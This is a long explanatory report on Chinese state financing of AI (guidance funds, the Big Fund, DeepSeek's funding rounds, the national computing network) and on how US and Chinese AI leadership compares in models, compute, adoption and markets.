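# Can authoritarian states sustain AI leadership through state spending, and how secure is the US lead?

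## What AI leadership means and what state spending would have to achieve

Leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) means being at or near the front in building and using the technology. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running survey by a research institute that tracks models and chips, places the United States and China far ahead of all other countries. China is an authoritarian state, meaning that its rulers cannot lose office through free elections and are not bound by independent courts or a free press. Its government has made AI a central aim of economic policy. Its 2026 five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, by the economist Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

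American AI policy depends heavily on how strong a rival one believes China to be. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. A large and durable lead would leave time for safety testing and regulation, but there would be much less time if Chinese public money could erase that lead.

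### Catching up, staying ahead, gaining power

The claim that China "is winning" in AI can mean that an authoritarian state can catch up, that it can stay ahead, or that being ahead would give it power over others. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

Catching up is the easiest of them, because a follower can copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls what Chinese laboratories do "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind a leader to reduce wind resistance. The laboratories train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and train on the same specialised material at lower cost. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their makers could not follow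 the United States. If these rough figures are about right, a small gap is poor evidence that China could lead, since a leading country would have nobody to copy and would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

A leader must also keep spending, because a single large public investment would not be enough. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a country that wanted to keep a constant share of that supply would need to buy about 15 times as much computing power after three years. Its spending would rise more slowly than that because computing gets cheaper.

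Whether a lead brings power is the most disputed of the claims. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, holds that the country with the most capable models gains military and cyber advantages and leverage in negotiation. Anthropic sells such models and wants tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding takes nearly the opposite view of what matters. Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, government and the armed forces, counts for more than inventing it. On that view a government could buy itself the best model in the world and gain little, if its hospitals and factories did not use it. (Ding told The Wire China that the United States is the better of the two at diffusion, which is not how most people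 tell the story.)

The disagreement is largely about how unusual AI is. Ding reasons from earlier general-purpose technologies, which took a long time to spread. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new military or hacking capability within weeks, and expects AI to speed up the development of its own successors. If so, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, and at the extreme could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all rivals. But Anthropic grants that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

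### Four ways to measure a lead

The best-known measure of AI leadership is the quality of the best models. Researchers compare frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, by their scores on sets of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an index on which American companies held the top places in late November 2026, with models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic ahead of the best Chinese one.

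A second measure is compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run models. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak processing rate. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. Such spreads are to be expected because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds for that reason. Counts by location or ownership also don't capture remote access, which lets a Chinese firm train a model on chips it rents in someone else's data centre.

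A third measure of AI leadership is use, and on this measure the United States trails. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or other content on request. The United Arab Emirates, a Gulf monarchy with no frontier AI laboratory, ranked first with 70.1%. The United States, which has the best models and the most compute, ranked 21st with 31.3%.

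China's rank on this measure is uncertain. It is not among Microsoft's top 25 economies, the last of which, Italy, had an adoption rate of 30.2%. Yet the official Chinese figure in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) is 602 million users, or 42.8%, which would put China eighth in Microsoft's table. The two sources count differently. Microsoft uses data from its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the coverage is thin in parts of China. Neither source measures how deeply firms have built AI into their work, which is closer to what Ding means by diffusion.

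Another measure of AI leadership is share of foreign markets. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), used website traffic to find that American chatbots and similar services drew about 93% of visits worldwide in August 2025. Earlier that year the Chinese share had jumped from 3% to 13% in two months, mostly because of the Chinese firm DeepSeek, but part of that gain did not last. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers send requests to many models, the Chinese share rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and its traffic shares don't measure revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

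China ranks first on other measures, including patents, publications and the rollout of robots, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. These may matter for the economy, but a country can lead on all of them without having a frontier model.

### What goes into a frontier model

Most frontier models are large language models, which generate text by predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Building one requires very large numbers of chips, each with high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. The developer installs the chips in data centres with enough electricity to run and cool them, and gathers training data, much of it text from the internet. Researchers design the model and run many experiments. In pre-training, the model predicts tokens in this text, and software adjusts its parameters, the numbers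 that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Post-training then improves the model using narrower material, such as worked examples and scored tasks. Finally, the developer runs the finished model for users, a stage called inference, which uses compute for every answer.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

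Epoch AI has worked out what MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic spent in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies whose stock-market filings give detailed accounts. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January–September | Z.ai, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
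| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |

Compute accounted for 57% to 70% of each company's spending. All three lost money, and Z.ai spent more than 11 times what it earned. A government can cover such losses as well as an investor can, so a state could fund much of the cost of a frontier model. But what that money would buy differs between inputs.

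State spending can easily provide electricity, land and buildings. A government can order and pay for power stations, and China already generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and Qian's main point is that power cannot replace missing chips and memory. Cheap electricity only makes inefficient ones more affordable to run.

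A state can also buy a good deal of data, including specialised collections, though it has less of a head start than people suppose. Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that the big Chinese platforms block outside crawlers, so laboratories in China and the US train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

To buy advanced chips, a country needs a willing seller and the approval of the seller's government. The most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and Washington applies export controls, rules that require a government licence before certain goods may go abroad. Chinese state spending can't directly change that, but it can pay for domestic replacements, which have had some results. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that the food-delivery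 company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese company whose chips are meant to replace Nvidia's, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Researchers can leave a country or decline to move there. Qian cites research finding that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, a gap that public money could in principle close. These researchers also want enough compute to try out their ideas, so China loses some of them because of its chip shortage. The American position is weaker on recruitment. The Next Web (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This is consistent with the high retention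 figure, which covers only researchers who had already settled there.

### Who competes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main American competitors at the AI frontier, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. The government does not own or run any of these companies, but its role has grown. Three successive administrations have restricted chip sales to China, and the Trump administration has a policy of promoting American AI abroad.

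The Chinese field is more crowded and more unusual. Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models. DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the phone and appliance maker Xiaomi has a model family, as do the internet giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. These companies compete fiercely, but they all work under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party, which sets priorities and can reward or punish any of them. The translator Ben Murphy observes in DigiChina's collection that China's state universities and research institutes produce a much larger proportion of scientific breakthroughs than their counterparts in the United States do. Chinese officials worry that companies do too little with the results.

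Other authoritarian states are well behind. The Gulf monarchies have capital and energy, and the public in the Emirates is unusually eager about AI, but these states rely on foreign technology for the most advanced work. Russia and Iran do too, and they also face sanctions.

Both the United States and China combine markets with state direction. China's latest plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners on state-funded projects, while American firms owe part of their advantage to government licensing rules that keep the best chips from their competitors. Chorzempa finds the two governments' AI plans strikingly similar in tone and differing mainly in the role of the state, with Washington mostly wanting to remove barriers and Beijing wanting to build up domestic supplies of what AI needs. The terms "democratic" and "authoritarian" describe how a country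 chooses and restrains its rulers, so they are not enough to judge how well its laboratories perform.

### What state money would have to do

State spending includes public budgets, state-controlled investment funds, state-directed bank lending, cheap land or electricity, and government purchases of computing services. Public budgets include those of provinces and cities, which play a large part in Chinese industrial policy. State spending excludes private firms' own investment, even where officials have encouraged it. It also excludes export controls and lenient regulation, although these state actions may be worth more than a subsidy.

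To help a country catch up, state spending would have to cover the losses of laboratories that are not yet profitable and secure compute for them. To keep the country ahead, it would have to grow every year, pay for experiments that nobody else has tried, and retain people who could work elsewhere. Turning a lead into power would also require spending to get AI used in firms, public services and the armed forces, and to win customers abroad.

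Whether any state can manage this depends on a series of questions, and failing an early one can make the later ones irrelevant. The first is how much the state spends compared with private investors on the other side. A large sum may still go into data centres that nobody needs, so the return matters as much as the total. Politics affects the return, because the officials who direct the money also decide what researchers may publish, which founders may prosper and who hears about failures. Extra money may also have little effect on chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the same DigiChina collection, regards advanced chipmaking as an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up, and thinks it can achieve more by using existing hardware better. The result of all these factors is a lead or a lag of some number of months. Its consequences depend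 on what AI can do by then, how quickly each side puts it to use, and how the other government responds.

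## How the Chinese state pays for AI

China has no single AI budget. Several ministries and many local governments channel public money to the industry through investment funds, bank loans, government purchases and cheap electricity. The press quotes very large sums, but these include targets, promises by investors and loans that companies must repay.

The table below sorts the main ways the Chinese state pays for AI. The fund figures come from Leia Wang's essay *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which draws on interviews with investors and others in China. The budget figure is from China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025), the loan figure from DigiChina's collection, and the forecast from Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

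| Instrument | Yuan | Date | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All government guidance funds | 7.7 trillion | End of 2024 | Commitments built up over two decades |
| Big Fund, first phase | 138.7 billion | 2014 | Size of the fund |
| Big Fund, second phase | 204 billion | 2019 | Size of the fund |
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion | 2024 | Size of the fund |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion | January 2025 | Size of the fund |
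| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion | 2025 | Size of the fund |
| Science and technology budget | 1.24 trillion | 2025 | Planned spending for one year, all fields |
| Loans to small and medium technology firms | 3.63 trillion | End of 2025 | Loans outstanding, all fields |
| Computing networks | 4 trillion | 2026–2030 | Official forecast of investment, mostly by companies |

Only the loan figure measures money that companies have certainly received, and it covers companies in all kinds of technology, not just AI. The rows also overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

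### The funds

A government guidance fund is a state-sponsored investment fund that buys stakes in firms in sectors the government favours and tries to attract private money. Unlike a grant, the investment makes the state a part-owner, and the state may make a profit when it sells its stake.

The 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) is the registered capital of 2,178 such funds, which is the amount their backers have promised to pay in. It includes partnerships with private companies to build infrastructure. Without these partnerships, Wang counts 6.44 trillion yuan of commitments against a target of 10.39 trillion. Quoting the target therefore overstates the commitments by about 60%, and the amount paid in may be lower than what was promised. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, though that category can include far more than frontier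 model developers.

The best-known of these funds is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, the central government's semiconductor fund. Its main initial backers were the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state bank. The first phase invested in chip manufacturers such as SMIC and YMTC and in their equipment suppliers. The third phase raised its capital from the finance ministry, local governments and state banks, according to a Financial Times report cited in etnet's *國家大基金據報洽談領投DeepSeek首輪融資，估值或達450億美元* (2026). The three phases total 687 billion yuan, or a little under $100 billion, over a decade.

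The National AI Industry Investment Fund is much smaller but more directly aimed at AI. The industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025, days after the US tightened its export controls on chips. It invests in young companies along the whole supply chain, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. Some of its 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund, so not all of it was new money.

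Later in 2025 the finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top economic planning agency, launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan. It covers biotechnology and quantum technology as well as AI and chips. Officials want it to attract about a trillion yuan, ten times its own size, from regional governments and private investors over its lifetime. Much of that would probably be public money too, given how much of the capital in Chinese investment funds now comes from the state.

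Cities and state companies also run their own funds. Shenzhen has set up a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics. In July 2026 China Life, a state company and the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan partnership to invest in semiconductor firms (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). In its filings the insurer described itself as a provider of "long-term and patient capital", a phrase the Party leadership has promoted since 2024.

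### Following one yuan to a start-up

The managers of national guidance funds rarely choose companies themselves. Money in the national venture capital fund passes through three tiers before it reaches a start-up.

The money comes from the Ministry of Finance, which launched the fund with the NDRC. The central leadership names the priority sectors in five-year plans and published summaries of high-level meetings. A national fund company then puts the money into three regional funds, which cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Each has registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan.

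Local officials have a good deal of influence. They change posts every three to five years and, for the sake of their careers, want to show measurable progress before they move. Many require companies that take state money to reinvest some of it in the local economy. A start-up might agree to open an office or a production line in a city it would not otherwise have chosen.

The regional fund passes the yuan on to a sub-fund, which a private venture capital firm typically runs. The investors who supply the money are called limited partners, and the firm that invests it is the general partner. Western limited partners mostly let the general partner choose the companies. Chinese state investors are often more hands-on, according to Wang. Some require the general partner to consult them on every decision, and some veto or pick companies themselves.

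Finally, the manager buys shares in the start-up, usually on stricter terms than a founder in California would expect. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy the shares back with interest if it misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on the stock exchange. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Chinese funds also have shorter lives than Western ones, so their managers need to cash out sooner.

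On paper the national fund can wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but the investors closest to the company receiving the money may want it back in three to five. These percentages cover the whole Chinese market and not only deals with state money, so private investors are responsible for some of this pressure. Even so, Beijing decides which industries the money goes to, while local officials and fund managers mostly decide which companies get it and how soon they must show results, which affects how much of it is wasted.

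### Why the state became the main early investor

Foreign investors funded much of China's first generation of internet companies. Firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs backed Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu early on. By Wang's figures, deals that included a foreign investor fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture investment in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Funds that raise money in dollars fell from nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

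Politics on both sides drove them out. In August 2023 President Biden signed an order that banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and required investors to report others. The order took effect in January 2025, but by then many firms had split off their Chinese branches or left.

Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap. New rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had been the largest source of private money for domestic funds. The crackdown on technology companies in 2021 frightened investors further. Listing a start-up in New York, the usual way for early backers to cash out, also became much harder. Chinese regulators forced the ride-hailing company DiDi to delist there, and Chinese companies risked removal under a new American law if American inspectors could not check their audits. Investors had little reason to back start-ups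 if they saw no way to sell their shares later, and in 2024 venture fundraising fell to its lowest level in almost a decade.

That year state capital supplied 82% of new contributions to the funds. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Wency Chen, 2026) cites the data provider Zerone, which puts the share of state-affiliated investors in committed private-equity capital at just under 79% in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025. Zerone's figures and the 82% figure measure somewhat different things and do not form one series. If Zerone is right, though, the state was already the main source of fund capital before most of the dollar funds left, and their departure left it as almost the only source.

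A share can also rise while the total market shrinks. China Banking News cites Tsinghua University figures showing that total Chinese equity investment fell 7.9% in 2024, to 638.1 billion yuan, its fourth consecutive annual decline. But investment in information technology grew 30.5%, to 91.5 billion yuan.

Private money may now be returning to the best-known AI companies. Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), MiniMax and several chip designers have listed on the stock market, which again gives early investors a way to sell their shares. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's collection that he expects more listings to follow.

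### The state's stake in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In May of that year, the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the company's first round of outside investment. The deal would have been the Big Fund's first publicly known investment in a developer of large language models.

In the end a different state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, invested a much smaller amount. DeepSeek's June round raised about 51 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund contributed about 980 million, just under 2% of the round, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, a Chinese news report on the company's investors. Business-registry data in etnet's *DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (2026) also list the fund as an investor, so its participation is fairly well established.

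The terms are less certain. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026) reports that investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling. Only the state fund invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its voting rights. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* notes that Reuters reported the same terms but could not independently verify them.

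At reported valuations of about 330 to 400 billion yuan, 980 million yuan would buy at most 0.3% of DeepSeek, which is too few votes to control the company. The exception made for the fund is better evidence of the government's standing than of DeepSeek's need for the money.

State-owned investors played a larger part in the second round, which reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, a report for the business newspaper Yicai, puts the state's share at 27%, or about 28 billion yuan. China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of the partnership through which the new investors invested, and China Telecom holds about 2.9%, but none of the three has a vote.

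DeepSeek has not confirmed the total of 105.5 billion yuan, but the registry entries are consistent with it. Tencent's registered share of 9.57% would be 10.1 billion yuan, and the press had reported that Tencent invested about 10 billion. Whether China Mobile's investment counts as state spending is debatable, since a state-owned phone company may have ordinary business reasons for wanting a stake. Either way, most of the money in both rounds came from private sources.

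### Loans, purchases and cheap power

The state also directs a great deal of bank lending. Loans to small and medium technology firms rose from 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024 to 3.63 trillion a year later. In March 2026 large banks began to lend more, and some aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%. Bank loans suit companies that sell products such as robots or server parts, but they are a poor fit for a heavily loss-making laboratory such as Z.ai, which has too little income to pay the interest.

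Direct budget spending on AI is harder to estimate. The 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, up 95.9 billion from the year before, covers all fields, so it gives only a rough ceiling on what might go to AI.

Government purchasing has no headline total. The Ministry of Finance has proposed that officials treat domestic products as 20% cheaper when they compare bids. Under that rule, a Chinese supplier's bid of 120 yuan would count as 96 and beat a foreign rival's bid of 100. Taxpayers would pay the extra 20 yuan, but no budget would record it as a subsidy.

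Local governments also help with running costs. Their energy subsidies have reportedly cut some data centres' power bills by up to half, on condition that the centres use Chinese AI chips.

Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in DigiChina's collection that incentives of this kind matter more than orders. Officials make the domestic option the cheapest one rather than telling companies which model to build or which chip to buy, and companies adjust early. Zhipu adapted its models to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips before the government had finished its latest five-year plan, because large public-sector contracts in practice required it. Sun worries that the technical bets built into these subsidies could be wrong, in which case many companies would have made the same mistake.

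### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The government published the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the years to 2030, in March 2026. Under the plan, the state is to build national clusters of computing centres, explore very large ones for AI, and place them near sources of renewable electricity. Government bodies are to buy computing services, and small and medium firms are to get computing at lower cost. Officials also want model developers, chip designers and cloud companies to work more closely together so that Chinese models run well on Chinese hardware. The plan also provides for national collections of training data and for sharing the risk of investments in new industries.

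One aim of the plan is to get more out of the chips China already has. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says local governments rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. State companies and agencies made this worse by keeping their own machines instead of renting from large cloud providers. A state-backed think tank puts cloud use in China at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. The plan therefore gives Beijing more say over where new centres go and encourages organisations to move to the cloud.

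Readers disagree about how ambitious the plan is. Chorzempa's count of mentions suggests that AI has become central. The equity analyst Chen Changhua, in the Caixin column *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), finds the tone "remarkably subdued". Both can be right, because most of the passages on AI concern its use in industry and public services. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work, only briefly, as something to explore. The plan is more a statement of direction than a budget. Ben Murphy, its translator, says it has many aspirations but few specifics, and most of the funding has come from elsewhere.

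### A national computing network

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported the largest of those sums. Unnamed sources said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The centres would be linked by 2028. With the power grid included, the total could reach 5 trillion yuan or more. The sources said the talks were at an early stage and details could change.

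Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, when they projected that new data infrastructure guidelines would lead to around 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. The $295 billion may therefore not be additional money. It works out at about $60 billion a year, which Trivium calls "peanuts" compared with what American cloud companies spend.

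The network is now official policy. The Party's Politburo made it one of six national infrastructure networks in April 2026, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipes and logistics. In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for building it, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. It is unclear whether those guidelines set either of Bloomberg's figures, the 2 trillion yuan or the 80% domestic share, so it is safest to treat the first as a projection and the second as a reported intention.

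Accounts of who will pay also differ. Bloomberg's sources expected most of the money to come from government bonds and state investment funds. But when the NDRC gave its own forecast in July, of 4 trillion yuan by 2030, its spokesman said that computing relies mainly on investment by companies. The accounts differ partly because Bloomberg's figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the NDRC's appears to include them. The spokesman's "companies" may also include state-owned ones like China Mobile. Even so, the 4 trillion yuan is not a government budget. A larger figure in the Chinese press, of more than 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone, covers all six networks and related fields, most of which have little to do with AI.

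State television compares the network to an electricity grid in *又一万亿级投资周期开启！“算”出我国数字经济新底座* (陈, 2026). A company or university describes the job it needs done, the system splits the job up and finds free capacity somewhere in the country, and the customer pays for what it uses. A centre that opened in Zhengzhou in April runs more than 60,000 Chinese AI chips. The broadcaster says pooling raised the use of connected machines from under half of capacity to full load. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from a state outlet promoting a state project.

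Making distant centres work on the same job is harder. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at a government-backed network laboratory, has reported tests in which training a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training it in one place. If that held for large models, China could use scattered chips more like one big cluster. But Liu's laboratory works on such networks, so it has an interest in good results, and the tests don't show that the method would work in routine use.

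China's total capacity for AI computing nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), which also reports more than 70 high-speed links between computing hubs and other regions. Provinces are now preparing their own plans for the six networks. 祝 (2026) reported in August, in *“六张网”建设加快推进，多地明确编制出台实施方案*, that Sichuan alone has listed 497 projects worth 1.89 trillion yuan, though listing a project does not commit anyone to fund it. Xi Jinping visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia in October, a week after the guidelines came out, and praised its growth but warned against disorderly expansion.

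## What the spending has produced and what it has wasted

Economists have traced where Chinese state investors put their money and what happened to the companies that received it. Their findings are more favorable than the many press stories about waste suggest, but they don't show that the money was well spent, because nobody has properly compared the gains with the cost.

### What happens to companies after the state invests

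The most detailed study, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), covers the guidance funds, which economists usually call government venture capital. It combines investment databases with company registration records to trace money from 1,863 state funds to 45,419 companies. The tracing runs through as many as four layers, because 73% of the money went into other funds first.

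Between 2000 and 2023 the state funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, an average of about $19 million each. The study's definition is very broad. It includes any firm whose official business description contains a keyword such as "machine learning", "big data" or "automation", and 1.4 million Chinese firms meet that test. Few of them can have much in common with a frontier laboratory such as DeepSeek.

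State and private funds put similar shares of their money into AI, but they chose different firms. Beraja and colleagues found that, before the investment, privately backed firms had made on average about three times as many major AI software products as state-backed firms. The state-backed firms then grew faster, and their software output had risen by around 500% by the end of 2023.

Fast growth is easier from a low base. Suppose a state-backed firm starts with 10 products and a private-backed firm with 30. If the state-backed firm grows by 500%, it gains 50 products and reaches 60. If the private-backed firm grows by only 200%, it gains 60 and reaches 90. The real private-backed firms also grew more slowly but finished with higher total output.

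Private investors often followed the state. Of the AI firms in the study, 4,115 received both state and private money, and the state invested first in about 71% of them. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a state fund had bought shares in the firm directly than when state money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors were responding to the government's choice of the firm and not just to the money. The effect was strongest for firms that had produced little software, about which outsiders had the least information.

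State funds may be good at spotting promising firms, or at least firms that suit the government's plans. But private investors may follow them simply because they want a company with political connections, as the paper acknowledges, so their investment is weak evidence that the state chose well.

The faster growth also does not prove that the spending paid for itself, because state funds may have picked firms that would have grown anyway. One sign of this is that firms backed by funds from their own region later outperformed firms backed from elsewhere, although the two groups had looked similar beforehand. Picking successful firms earns money for a fund, but the country gains only if the state's help makes firms achieve more than they otherwise would. The study also measures software output rather than profit or quality, and its databases may over-represent successful deals. Beraja and colleagues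 call for more evidence on whether the gains in innovation justify the investment.

A newer study, *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026), compares this kind of investment with ordinary subsidies, using a legal reform as a natural experiment. From 2015, an amended Budget Law made it harder for local governments to borrow off the books, and a separate notice stopped them from setting their own subsidy rates. The cities that had subsidised companies most heavily had to cut back the most, so the study compares them with cities that had relied less on subsidies.

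Cities that had subsidised heavily turned to buying shares. In a city with 1% higher earlier subsidies, the number of state venture investments rose by an extra 0.38% after the reform, and the number of private ones by an extra 0.35%. By the early 2020s government investors accounted for about 40% of Chinese venture deals. Fewer new firms opened in the affected cities, but those that did had more capital. Patents from these cities also received more citations. The number of patents granted rose too, but that result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for different trends in each province.

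This is reasonable evidence that buying shares works better than giving subsidies. It doesn't show that either is better than leaving companies alone, and it doesn't fully separate the effect of more state investment from that of fewer subsidies.

Cheng and colleagues find that the state favours older companies with more capital, while Beraja and colleagues find that it favours AI firms with weaker records. These findings are compatible, because the same company can fit both descriptions. An established machinery maker that has added "automation" to its business description, for example, would have plenty of capital and very little AI software. If many of the state's AI investments are of this kind, they probably do more to spread AI through industry than to advance frontier models.

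### What industrial policy costs the economy

A state fund can profit while the economy as a whole loses, because the workers, land and credit that go to favoured companies are no longer available to others. *Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost China about 4% of GDP a year. It also estimates that industrial policy lowers total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%.

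The 1.2% is the better measure of waste because it is output that China loses by having resources in the wrong places. Subsidies, for instance, tend to make companies produce too much. Much of the 4% is a transfer from taxpayers to companies, which may still use it to make something useful. The 1.2% estimate covers all favoured industries, so it doesn't show how well the AI spending worked. It also leaves out what a secure supply of chips might be worth to a government that fears losing access to foreign ones.

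A more positive 2026 study of Chinese firms, summarised in VoxChina's *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?*, finds that preferential credit can raise productivity. The argument is that China's economy was distorted before the policy began. If banks lend too much to inefficient state companies, for example, cheap loans for better firms in other sectors could correct part of the problem. This finding doesn't directly contradict the IMF estimate, because it concerns only credit, while the IMF estimate also covers subsidies, land, tax breaks and trade barriers.

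The wider record of industrial policy is mixed. *Unpacking China's industrial policy and its implications for Europe* (García-Herrero and Schindowski, 2024) finds success in some sectors but not all. *A New Wave of Industrial Policy in Asia-Pacific* (Arias, 2026) finds that the gains linked to industrial policy across the region are mostly small and short-lived. In *Economist Loren Brandt on China's Industrial Policy*, published by Stanford's SCCEI, Brandt points out that China's productivity growth has stalled since the mid-2000s despite huge investment in research. He thinks industrial policy may be one of the causes.

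If the IMF estimate is about right, industrial policy costs China a little over 1% of its output. That is a large sum in an economy of China's size, but a government that sees AI as a matter of national power could easily decide to pay it.

### How the money goes to waste

Wei, Ang and Jia found in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* that by 2021 only 26% of guidance funds had raised as much capital as they planned, and only about a third had made even one investment. Inland funds fell especially short, partly because good private partners and promising companies were scarce there. Officials also struggled to judge the funds' performance, because technology investments take years to show results and the funds have several aims besides profit.

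Leadership changes made this worse, because officials rotate every few years and a new one may have little interest in finishing a predecessor's projects. According to Wang, companies also often give up longer-term work to pay for the short-term projects that local reinvestment conditions require.

The clauses that force companies to buy back investors' shares can turn a delay into a crisis. A company might miss its deadline for a stock-market listing simply because the market is weak. Guidance from China's highest court gives investors six months to use their buy-back rights after a missed target triggers them, so each fund has a reason to demand its money before the others do, as in a bank run. Wang reports that funds have begun to enforce the clauses aggressively, pursuing the personal assets of founders who are liable and placing those who can't pay on a national debtor blacklist.

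On paper, such clauses protect a fund from losses, but they are badly suited to a company whose main product may need ten years of research. They may also discourage founders from taking state money. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment which found that Chinese firms often resist state-linked investors because they expect interference in management.

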